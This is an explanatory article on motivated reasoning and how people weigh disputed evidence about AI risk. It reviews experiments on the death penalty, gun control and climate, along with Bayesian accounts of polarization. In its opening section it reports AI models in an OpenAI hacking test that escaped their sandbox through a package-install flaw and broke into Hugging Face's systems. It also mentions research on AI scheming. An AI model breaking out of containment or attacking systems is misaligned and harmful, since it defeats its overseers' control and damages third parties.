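# Motivated reasoning about disputed evidence of AI risk

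## What motivated reasoning is, and why evidence about AI harm is open to it

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a wish for a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence, usually without the person noticing. Social psychologists have argued about it for decades, and much of the recent work concerns public disputes over facts, such as whether human activity warms the climate or whether gun laws reduce crime. Commentators now also say that people disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is because each side believes what suits it. That claim can be tested, but the relevant studies vary a good deal in quality.

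In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its models, during a test of their hacking ability, had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through an undisclosed flaw in the software that let them install packages, according to Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026). In a post that spread very widely, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described three successive "secret AI civilizations", the last of which took over part of OpenAI. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called this account "dangerously misleading". Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing and containment needed to get much better, but he objected to Patel's language. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously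 misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes both men and takes Seth's side.

People could split like this for several reasons without fooling themselves. A reader who already thought AI agents were likely to act together against their makers should come away from the same report with a different view than one who thought it very unlikely. Readers may also differ in how much they trust the source. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Hindustan Times (*‘Primarily a PR story’*) that the disclosure was mostly public relations, because a company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful and worth investing in. People with different values could also agree on what happened and still want different laws. Patria.cz's *Autonomní agent AI se při bezpečnostním testu vymkl kontrole, uvedla OpenAI* reported that the Democratic congressman Greg Casar responded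 by calling for mandatory independent testing, while Townhall, a conservative outlet, complained in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) that Congress was using the episode to expand government authority.

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from people answering different questions. The security specialists whom Origo quoted mostly blamed OpenAI for failing to seal the test environment. Blaming OpenAI doesn't settle how dangerous the models are, since a person can consistently believe that the engineers were careless and that the models are alarming.

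And then there is the remaining possibility, that somebody wanted one answer. Nobody can tell from the posts and articles alone whether that happened.

### Directional goals and their limit

Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) gave psychologists their standard account of how wishes can influence reasoning. In the 1970s, critics had pointed out that every experiment offered as proof of wishful thinking could also be explained without it. People might draw flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible given what they already believed. Some theorists concluded that no experiment could settle the matter. Kunda thought the dispute had continued because researchers had not worked out how wishes would affect reasoning, so she proposed a mechanism.

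She used "motivation" to mean any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and she distinguished two kinds. People with an accuracy goal want the correct conclusion, whatever it is, so they use the beliefs and rules of inference they consider most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular conclusion, so they use the beliefs and rules most likely to lead to it.

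The evidence for accuracy goals was already fairly strong in 1990. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their verdict in a simulated murder trial gave less undue weight to what they had read first. This happened only if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict, so the expectation seems to have changed how they read. But wanting to be right doesn't guarantee good reasoning. In another study, people who expected to justify their predictions were swayed more by irrelevant information than other people were, apparently because they thought harder about all the information.

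Directional goals influence beliefs indirectly, by affecting the memories and theories people use to reach a conclusion. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe that they will succeed academically recall past successes more readily than failures. They may also build a theory about why their temperament suits study. Then they look over what they have gathered, find it reasonable, and conclude that they will succeed. They do not notice that they would have recalled different memories if they had wanted to believe something else. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this state.

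People therefore believe what they want, in her words, "only to the extent that reason permits". They try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they give up that conclusion.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much room evidence can leave for motivated reasoning, because readers can support opposite views of it without inventing anything. Those who would like it to have been harmless can cite security researcher Dan Guido's remark, reported by Origo, that the containment failed while the safety protections were off. Those who already fear AI can cite Patria.cz's report that Hugging Face's co-founder was astonished that the whole attack ran autonomously.

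### Group membership and the perception of danger

Kunda's directional goals could be of any kind, such as vanity, comfort or money. The most influential proposal about public disputes, Dan Kahan's (2016) *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, is narrower. It starts from the fact that Americans' views on whether humans are heating the earth tend to go together with their views on whether concealed handguns raise the murder rate, even though these are separate questions with separate bodies of evidence. Americans who differ about liberty and equality also argue more fiercely about whether human-caused warming is real than about whether progressive taxation is just, though only the second is a question of values.

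Kahan's explanation is that some factual positions have become a "badge of membership" in groups that matter to people, and that people credit or dismiss information according to whether it fits their group's position. He calls this politically motivated reasoning. The more general term is identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's standing in a group with a known position on the disputed fact. The group can be a political party, a profession or a circle of friends.

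The idea comes from the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in *Risk and Culture* (1982). Kahan summarises the theory in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*. Douglas classified ways of life on two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves, and "grid" is how far such things as rank, sex and office determine who may do what. The theory claims that calling conduct dangerous invites restrictions on it and blame for those who engage in it, so a given set of perceived dangers will support one way of life and threaten another. It also claims that people tend to adopt the perceptions of danger that support their own way of life. The main example was environmental risk. Individualists would tend to dismiss it, since taking it seriously leads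 to limits on commerce. Hierarchists would take it as an accusation against the people in charge. Egalitarians would find it easy to believe, because they already regard commerce and industry as sources of injustice.

Early attempts to test this had measurement problems. Karl Dake used a separate scale for each worldview. Later researchers found that the items on a scale often correlated poorly with one another, and that one person could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, in which case the theory predicts nothing about him. Kahan and his collaborators replaced these with two continuous scales, which give each person a single position and are much more internally consistent. Still, a correlation between worldview and fear cannot by itself show that a wish to fit in produced the fear.

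The cultural theory does not clearly predict how people will respond to warnings about AI. With nuclear power or pesticides, the industry said its product was safe and its opponents disagreed, so people who distrusted business tended to believe in the danger. But some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that build it. An egalitarian who dislikes big companies could believe the warnings because they count against the product, or disbelieve them because a company issued them. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, takes the second view and attributes the alarm in July to a willingness to accept "industry-led narratives" uncritically.

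Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, argues that motivated reasoning may benefit a person even when it leads to false beliefs. One ordinary citizen has no measurable effect on the climate or on climate policy, either as a voter or as a consumer, so being wrong about warming does her no harm. But if she says the wrong thing about it among people who regard the subject as a test of character, she can lose friends and the support she depends on. It is therefore in her interest to believe what her group believes and, if she is good with arguments and numbers, to use that skill to defend the belief. (Kahan and others tested this last point in *Motivated numeracy*, the gun-control experiment, which is covered with the other classic experiments.) Each person's choice is sensible, but together these choices make it harder for a democracy to agree on what the evidence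 shows.

The argument shows only that such reasoning would be useful to a person, and people don't always develop useful habits. It also assumes that friends punish dissent on the question at hand, which is plausible for climate change in some American circles but needs checking elsewhere.

### Confirmation bias and disagreement about values

Confirmation bias is any tendency to favour what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. Kahan gives the example of a man convinced that humans are not changing the climate. He learns that the US National Academy of Sciences says they are, infers that its members must know little about the subject, and gives their report no weight. He has used his existing belief to decide how much the new evidence counts. He may have no stake in the answer, and perhaps got the belief from a bad book.

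From the outside, confirmation bias looks just like identity-protective cognition, because a person who protects a group identity also favours evidence that agrees with what she already thinks. In her case, though, loyalty to the group produced both the old belief and the treatment of the new evidence. Kahan insists on the distinction because it leads to different predictions. If a piece of evidence comes to imply something different for the group, the loyal partisan should weigh it differently, while someone with plain confirmation bias should weigh it as before. Many researchers still treat the two as the same. People without either bias can also show a similar pattern when they weigh the evidence identically under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability, but still end up far apart because they began far apart.

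Disagreement about values is different again. Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2 per cent. One wants development to stop until the figure falls, while the other thinks that new medicines justify the risk. No study of AI systems will resolve their disagreement, and neither is biased. In practice, disputes about values and evidence often mix. A person who wants fewer regulations has a reason to hope that the danger is small, and that hope can influence how they judge the evidence.

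### Where the theory predicts trouble, and whether AI fits

Kunda's limit and Kahan's argument about the consequences of error together suggest that motivated reasoning is worst when a position on a factual question marks membership of a group, the evidence leaves room for interpretation, and being wrong does the individual little harm. People do not split along party lines over the date of the next eclipse, because nobody could construct a justification for disputing it. A man deciding whether a frozen pond will bear his weight has a strong reason to get it right, whatever his friends think.

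AI harm may meet all three conditions, to different degrees. On membership, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in *Why smart people make weak arguments*, say that opposing AI has become a signal of moral seriousness among academics, writers and artists, and that anyone who dissents draws criticism from many people at once. Online, people arguing about catastrophic risk call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". It is less clear whether ordinary voters associate a view of AI with their party, but surveys can measure this.

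Evidence about AI harm leaves room for interpretation. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that AI companies had logged at least tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents, most of them not known to have caused harm in the real world. A worried reader will focus on the number and a doubtful one on the lack of known harm, but neither can conclude much without knowing how many runs produced those incidents. Claims about future systems leave even more room. Seth Herd, who worked on cognitive bias before he moved into AI safety, argues in *Motivated reasoning confirmation bias and AI risk theory* that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, as it is for theories of how to keep AI under control. He also thinks that laboratory measurements understate the effect of bias, because small biases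 at each step of a long argument compound. That could be right, but long arguments also give other people more places to catch a mistake.

Judgments about AI are not all equally open to motivated reasoning, because the consequences of error differ. A newspaper reader's opinion of AI has no effect on AI, but an engineer who decides how tightly to isolate a test environment finds out fairly soon if he was wrong. Even experts wait a long time for correction when they make predictions about the next decade, and Kahan leaves open whether professional training protects them from this kind of bias.

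All of this is only a reason to suspect motivated reasoning about AI. Experiments, surveys and studies of experts are needed to show whether it happens and how large the effect is.

### Who might have a motive

Everyone in the dispute can be suspected of motivated reasoning. Members of political parties have the usual reasons to follow their side, and they may also favor or oppose regulation. The staff of AI companies have money and reputation at stake, although it is hard to say which way this biases them. They gain if customers and regulators think the product is safe, and if Thickstun is right, they also gain when investors think it is frighteningly capable. Kumar and colleagues think the company heads who make grand predictions are more likely to have come to believe their own publicity than to be lying.

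The fullest argument that motivated reasoning may affect AI safety researchers comes from people who work in the field, at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers raised their animals almost as children and hoped for a historic discovery. They noted down the most impressive signs and did not count the rest. The field collapsed after Herbert Terrace, who had begun as an enthusiast, recorded his chimpanzee's sessions and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar hazard in AI safety, where a small, tight-knit community may over-interpret odd behaviour because it is sincerely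 worried about AI. They do not say that scheming is impossible or even unlikely. They base their case on the researchers' circumstances and on faults in the published work, and do not measure anyone's bias. There are also pressures in the other direction, since many people in AI safety like technology and would be delighted to learn that AI is safe.

Critics also have motives. Kumar and colleagues write mainly about intellectuals and artists who dismiss AI as unreliable, wasteful or built on theft, and they point to threats to these people's income and status. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who says that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber, though they grant that taxi drivers know a lot about taxis. People who doubt claims of catastrophic risk are a different but overlapping group. A writer who has said for years that these systems are weak has something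 to lose when one of them breaks into a company. But not everyone fits neatly into one camp. Marcus found Patel's account of the incident misleading, yet four weeks later was publicising the tens of thousands of other incidents and attacking the US government for doing nothing about them.

As Kumar and colleagues point out, a person's motive does not refute their argument. Motives are also easy to invent. If a safety researcher reports danger, a critic can say she wanted to be proved right, and if she reports none, that she wanted permission to build. The same could be said of a nuclear engineer or an epidemiologist. To test whether motive affects how people judge evidence, researchers have to keep the evidence the same and vary what readers stand to gain from it. They first tried this on evidence about guns, climate and the death penalty.

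## Experiments on gun control, climate and the death penalty

The best-known evidence that people's views move further apart when they read the same facts comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 Stanford University undergraduates two studies they had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't.

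Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent opinions, 24 for capital punishment and 24 against. Each student read a card with the result of one study and reported, on a scale from −8 to 8, how far it had changed his or her mind. A second card described the study's method and what critics had said about it. The student then rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, wrote an essay explaining the ratings, and reported any change of mind again. The student then repeated these steps with a study on the other side. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared places with and without the death penalty. Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which finding, so a general preference for one kind of research could not explain the results.

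Supporters of capital punishment rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 1.5 on average, and the study that found none at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3, so they thought poorly of both studies, but more so of the one that contradicted their view. Ratings of how convincing the studies were were similar. Guess and Coppock (2020), who re-examined and repeated the experiment, report these figures in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*.

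The famous finding is that, by the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Everyone had read the same two studies, which should have roughly cancelled out. Lord and colleagues concluded that giving both sides of a dispute the same mixed evidence may push them further apart.

Some of their own data points the other way. When students had seen only a card with the bare result, both groups moved with the evidence. The result showing deterrence moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points towards capital punishment, and the result showing none moved them 0.7 and 0.9 points away from it. But each group moved further for the result it liked, so supporters were already 0.6 points more in favour overall and opponents 0.5 points more against. These shifts grew to the full 1.5 and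 1.7 points after the students read about methods and criticisms, when even the study they disliked pushed each group further towards its own side. This fits Kunda's view that people need material to build a justification from, since a list of objections gives readers something to use against a study they dislike, while a bare number is hard to argue with.

### Whether the students' views really hardened

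Lord and colleagues asked students how much their opinions had changed instead of comparing their opinions before and after. A person who has just written an essay criticizing the other side may well feel surer without having changed position. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies and found polarization on capital punishment in people's own reports of change. But according to Guess and Coppock, no repeat of the experiment that measured opinions before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, give the original finding slightly more support. They think that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent, and that some apparent polarization is neutral people forming a moderate opinion.

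The experiment also had no comparison group. All 48 students read one study on each side, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if they had read two on the same side, or none. Guess and Coppock first copied the procedure exactly with 118 people online and got very similar results. Supporters rated the quality of the study that supported their view 3.2 points higher than that of the other study, and opponents rated theirs 2.8 points higher. Both groups also said that their views had hardened, and they reported a larger shift than the Stanford students had.

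These 118 people were part of a larger experiment that randomly assigned how many favourable and unfavourable studies each person read. Guess and Coppock compared people who had read different numbers of each and found that opinions moved in the direction of the evidence. Each unfavourable study lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and liberals' belief by about a fifth of a point. In another of their experiments, videos arguing for a higher minimum wage raised the minimum wage Republicans wanted by about 80 cents an hour, and videos arguing against an increase lowered the one Democrats wanted by about $1.38.

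An experiment on gun control did produce one hint of backlash, but the effect was weak and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It appeared among people who said gun control mattered little to them, the group in which the theory would least predict it.

The finding that people judge unwelcome studies more harshly replicates very well, but the finding that their opinions harden does not. The two results are compatible, because someone who gives contrary evidence half the weight it deserves still moves toward the other side, though more slowly than they should.

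### What people do with unwelcome arguments

A reader's rating of an argument does not show how they reached it. The two experiments in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, search harder for ways to refute them, and judge them weaker. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) looked for the same behaviour on two issues that make Americans angry, gun control and affirmative action. Taber and Lodge suspected that earlier researchers had often failed to find bias because their materials were too dull to provoke it, so they took their arguments from campaign groups and party platforms.

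Taber and Lodge's participants were 126 students in one study and 136 in another, all from introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University. The researchers repeatedly told them to be objective and said they would have to explain the controversy to other students. This should have encouraged them to aim for accuracy. The students rated the strength of four arguments on each side while a computer secretly timed them.

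On average, the students spent only one or two seconds longer on uncongenial arguments, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among students who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue, the difference was four to seven seconds, or 25 to 50 per cent more reading time. In the second study, Taber and Lodge asked students to write down their thoughts. Students wrote far more thoughts about uncongenial arguments than congenial ones, and nearly all their thoughts about the uncongenial arguments were hostile. Many simply wrote that they didn't like the argument, although they had been told to leave their feelings out of it.

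Taber and Lodge also let students choose what to read. A computer screen listed the sources of sixteen hidden arguments, such as the National Rifle Association or a group campaigning against handguns, and each student could open eight. Politically knowledgeable students took 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Students who knew little about politics were much more even-handed. Taber and Lodge thought this was because they lacked the motive and the knowledge to defend their views, not because they were fairer.

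Unlike Lord and colleagues, Taber and Lodge measured opinions before and after with the same six questions, and still reported polarization. Knowledgeable students who rated the affirmative action arguments held views about 27 per cent more extreme afterwards. Students with little knowledge or weak feelings mostly did not polarize, nor did those who had treated the arguments evenly.

This is better evidence of hardening than the 1979 experiment provides, but I would not lean on it heavily.

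The comparisons rest on groups of about forty students, some of the results were significant only under a lenient statistical test, and no group answered the questions twice without reading arguments in between. Guess and Coppock did randomly assign people different amounts of evidence, and they found no such effect among those with extreme opinions. Heated campaign arguments may still harden people's opinions in a way that tables of murder rates do not.

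Taber and Lodge are also unsure whether to call the behaviour irrational. A person who has thought about gun control for years has some reason to trust her conclusions over a paragraph written by the other side's lobbyists. They concede that someone could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout their article. They do call it irrational when a reader distorts new information so that it always supports her view, because nothing could then correct her.

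### The skin cream and the gun ban

An argument can be good or bad in many ways, so it is hard to say that a reader has misjudged one. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used a problem with a right answer. They showed people a two-by-two table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. In one version, some cities had banned citizens from carrying concealed handguns and others had not, and the table gave the number of cities in each group where crime rose or fell over the next year. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the problem with these counts:

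| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Total | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 298 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 128 | 84% |

Participants in such a task see only the four counts, without the totals or percentages, so they have to work out the proportions themselves. Crime rose in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75 per cent) and in 107 of the 128 without one (84 per cent), so on these figures the ban goes with less crime. The raw counts make the ban look harmful, because crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in only 75. Crime also rose in more cities with a ban than without one, but there are more than twice as many cities with a ban.

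Swapping the two column headings reverses the correct answer without changing the numbers. In the swapped version, crime fell in 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and in 84 per cent of the others, so the ban is associated with more crime, although the largest number in the table makes it look effective. Kahan and colleagues used both versions. They also gave other people the same task with the numbers relabelled as patients who did or did not use a new skin cream, and whose rashes got better or worse. Each person saw one of the four tables.

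The polling firm YouGov recruited the sample of 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. The participants also took a test of numeracy, the ability to draw correct conclusions from numbers, and averaged 3.7 correct answers. Overall, 59 per cent got the table problem wrong, which is worse than chance, because the obvious shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. In the skin-cream version, political views made no noticeable difference, and only people in about the top tenth for numeracy did well, with 75 per cent of them answering correctly.

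When the data concerned the gun ban, the share of correct answers in that top group fell to 57 per cent. Liberal Democrats did better when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when the data showed that it increased crime. Kahan and colleagues estimated that among people with low numeracy, those whose side the data favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side it contradicted. The gap was 45 points among people with high numeracy.

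This second figure made the study famous. Kahan and colleagues found that the gap was larger among people who are good with numbers, whereas the common view that people quarrel over scientific questions because they don't understand science predicts a smaller one. They thought that numerate people accepted what the big number in the table suggested if they liked it, and did the division if they didn't. They thought less numerate people also wanted to reject an unwelcome answer but lacked the skill to find the flaw in it.

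The pattern of correct answers fits this explanation. When the data fit their political views, high numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 21 percentage points for conservatives and 32 for liberals. When the data did not fit their views, the increases were 3 and 11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People were not just choosing their party's answer without looking at the data, because less numerate people could have done that as easily, and they did much worse.

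The gap grew by 20 points, from 25 to 45, but the margin of error was 16 points either way, so the true increase could be as low as 4. Kahan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people with average politics and average numeracy were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed the ban increasing crime. The suggested reason is that many Americans of all political views already expected such a ban to fail. If so, people's expectations affected how they read the table, regardless of what their party wanted.

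### What the repeats found

Other researchers have repeated the table task many times, including with AI labels. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that reproduced the greater division among more numerate people, six that failed to, and three with mixed results. The successful replication was Nurse and Grant's (2020) Australian study of climate change.

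Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) got a more typical result in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*. They used migration policy instead of guns and again found that people read the table in line with their politics, but the most numerate were no more divided than anyone else. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, publicly committed to an analysis plan before collecting a large sample. Later researchers have cited their study as a failure to replicate, while Stagnaro and colleagues count it among the mixed results.

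*Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports an experiment in which people judged two fictitious studies with different outcomes. Their attitudes affected their judgments, and more numerate people were better at telling the two outcomes apart. Numeracy did not significantly change how strongly people favoured their own side, but the data were too weak to rule out such an effect.

Kahan and Peters responded to the early failures to replicate their result by saying that a fair test needed a large sample of typical Americans, and that their critics had used small samples of people who were easy to recruit. Stagnaro and colleagues then recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that it was suitable. They used the numbers from Kahan's experiment and added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability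 and taxes to the original topic of gun control.

The effect of numeracy on the gap disappeared. More numerate people were more likely to read the table correctly, and the benefit was almost identical whether or not the answer suited their politics. For gun control alone, the result leaned the other way. People in the lower half for numeracy did 19 points better when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for the upper half, but the effect of numeracy on the gap was not statistically significant. With about 470 people per topic, the gun-control test was probably a little smaller than Kahan's, but across all five topics the estimated effect was very close to zero.

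Kahan's more basic finding still held. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan's gaps were much larger, at 25 and 45 points, but he compared fairly committed partisans, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

Stagnaro and colleagues' result concerns only numeracy. Taber and Lodge's claim was about political knowledge, and a person can know which groups support gun control without being able to compare two fractions. The result therefore doesn't prove that well-informed people are less biased, but it does undermine the popular idea that being good with numbers makes a partisan worse at reading unwelcome data.

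Even the basic effect does not appear everywhere. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every topic, whichever conclusion the data supported. The parties were bitterly divided over these subjects in the United States, so the result counts against the idea that bias appears wherever they disagree.

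### Whether both parties are equally biased

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 participants. In each experiment, people judged information that was identical except for whether it favoured their political side. People tended to rate information more highly when it favoured their side, with an average correlation of 0.245, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings. The correlation was nearly the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Experimenters tend to choose issues the parties already fight over, so the average probably overstates the bias on an ordinary question.

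In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) objected to the conclusion. Two groups can favour their own side by the same amount without being equally wrong. Suppose one man accepts that humans are warming the climate and another denies it, and each marks down a contrary study by two points. They get the same bias score, but the first has discounted a study that conflicts with a great deal of other evidence, and his belief is still correct. The experiments measure how differently people treat two pieces of information, not how far their beliefs are from the truth. Likewise, if people who fear AI and people who doubt the danger mark down unwelcome studies equally, one side could still be much closer to right.

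### Corrections that backfire

For some years, many people believed that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. The idea of this "backfire effect" came mainly from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010), which found that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to think it had them.

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. It chose partisan issues where a backfire seemed most likely, but found no correction that reliably produced one. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. This agrees with Guess and Coppock's findings on evidence about the death penalty and the minimum wage.

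### Wishes and existing beliefs

People tend to judge evidence more favorably when it favors their side, but it is harder to say why. In most of these experiments, the people who wanted a conclusion already believed it, and belief alone can lead a reader to doubt a contrary study. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even the pattern Lord and colleagues reported is consistent with evaluating the evidence without bias.

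Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of politics from that of existing belief by accounting for what participants already believed about the policy in their table. Agreement with a person's politics then added 8.1 points to the chance of a correct answer, and agreement with their existing belief added another 6.1. Politics therefore seemed to have an effect that belief did not explain. But a survey answer measures only crudely what someone believes and how firmly, so some of the 8.1 points may still come from beliefs the survey missed.

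## Experiments that separate motive from prior belief

A cancer specialist who reads that a herbal remedy shrinks tumours will probably decide that the study is a bad one. She may not want the remedy to fail, but given what she knows about tumours, a faulty study seems likelier to her than a miraculous herb. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, credits this comparison to Lord and colleagues. Prior belief, rather than motive, could also explain the results of their own death penalty experiment.

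Distrust of a source has the same effect. A reader who has caught a newspaper in several errors will discount its next story whether or not she likes the story. A reader's values can also affect how she judges an argument. One argument Taber and Lodge took from opponents of gun control was that handgun accidents had killed fewer than 15 children under six. Kim points out that a supporter of gun control might find this weak because she cares more about those children than about the right to bear arms, not because she is defending her party.

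### Two readers of one report

Bayes' rule shows how far apart two people can end up without any wish to do so. It is easiest to follow in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A person's prior is the probability she gave the claim before seeing the new evidence, and it determines her starting odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence should raise her confidence in the claim if this ratio is above 1 and lower it if the ratio is below 1.

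Suppose two readers both think it 50 per cent likely (odds of 1 to 1) that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous. A company that builds such systems then publishes an alarming report about them. The first reader thinks such a report is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so her odds become 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The second reader thinks that a company would hide a real danger, and that companies publish alarming reports mainly to look important. He thinks the report is only two thirds as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, so his odds become 2 to 3, or 40 per cent. Although both readers began with the same estimate and read the same report, their estimates now differ by 40 percentage points.

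Different priors alone could not have moved the two readers in opposite directions. For that, they have to disagree about what the report is evidence of. If one had started at 90 per cent and the other at 10, and both had accepted a likelihood ratio of 4, they would have moved to about 97 and 31 per cent. They would still disagree, but both would be more worried than before.

But if an alarming report lowers the second reader's estimate, the absence of one has to raise it. The table adds figures, also invented, for how likely each reader thinks such a report is.

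| | Chance of a report if the danger is real | Chance of a report if it isn't | Belief after a report | Belief after no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Second reader | 20% | 30% | 40% | 53% |

A reader who took comfort from the report, and would have taken the same comfort from silence, would be breaking Bayes' rule. That would be a good reason to suspect that he wanted comfort. In real life it is hard to catch him at it, because the company either publishes or doesn't, and nobody sees what he would have made of the alternative. (Readers did disagree along these lines about real company reports, which a later section covers.)

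### Rational polarization

What happened to the two readers is called rational polarization. In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out when it can occur. If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, their beliefs can't move in opposite directions, however far apart they began. Their beliefs can do so if the meaning of the evidence also depends on another fact they disagree about, which in the example is how companies with dangerous products behave.

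Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, apply this kind of reasoning to research on why Americans disagree about the climate. They treat a belief as a best guess held with some degree of confidence. New information shifts the guess more if the person finds it credible, and less if she was already confident. The model allows people to differ in what they find credible. A man who distrusts scientists and trusts his newspaper can therefore dismiss a scientific report, accept an article about a climate hoax and remain a sceptic while trying his best to get the right answer. Someone who twisted the same two documents to protect his scepticism would end up with the same belief.

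Much of the evidence cited for motivated reasoning could also be explained by prior beliefs. In an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, a message about the scientific consensus on global warming increased belief in it among all Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about politics, but not among Republicans who knew a lot. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been defending their side, or they may already have had a sincerely low opinion of climate scientists. In another experiment, Zhou showed Republicans one of eight messages in favour of government action on the climate. None of the messages increased support, and three reduced it. Even this could happen without a motive, since someone who thinks a speaker is knowledgeable but has opposite interests may sensibly do the reverse of what the speaker recommends.

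Druckman and McGrath think the climate studies can't show how common motivated reasoning is. Why people reject evidence also affects how to communicate with them. When people reject a report because they don't trust whoever wrote it, a communicator should find evidence that meets their standards, but better evidence may not help much if they reject it because they want to keep their belief.

They add that people can process information without favouring their side and still end up wrong. Americans of both parties become more convinced of global warming on unusually hot days, which are poor evidence of it. In a study by van der Linden, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory made both liberals and conservatives less likely to believe that scientists agree about climate change. A false belief is therefore no better evidence of motive than a harsh review is.

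*Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that the usual experimental design can't separate political motive from prior belief. In this design, researchers randomly assign people evidence that either suits their politics or doesn't, as with the gun-ban table in the motivated numeracy experiment. Kahan had proposed such designs specifically to distinguish politically motivated reasoning from a sincere search for the truth. But people's prior beliefs usually match their politics, so a result that suits a liberal's politics is usually also the one she expected. To show that motive is the cause, researchers would have to randomly assign the motive while leaving people's beliefs unchanged, and Kim notes that there is no clear guidance on how to do that.

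### Evidence that carries no information

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) kept people's motives as they were and gave them messages from which a person following Bayes' rule could learn nothing. Any consistent response to these messages has to come from something other than Bayesian updating.

His model is Bayes' rule with one extra term. In logarithms, where multiplying becomes adding, it reads:

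log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio + φ × (appeal of the claim being true − appeal of its being false)

The last term represents the motive. The part in brackets is how much more attractive the person finds one answer than the other, and φ is how much that attraction sways her. If φ is zero, she follows Bayes' rule. If it is above zero, she behaves as if she had received a second piece of evidence that always favours the answer she likes.

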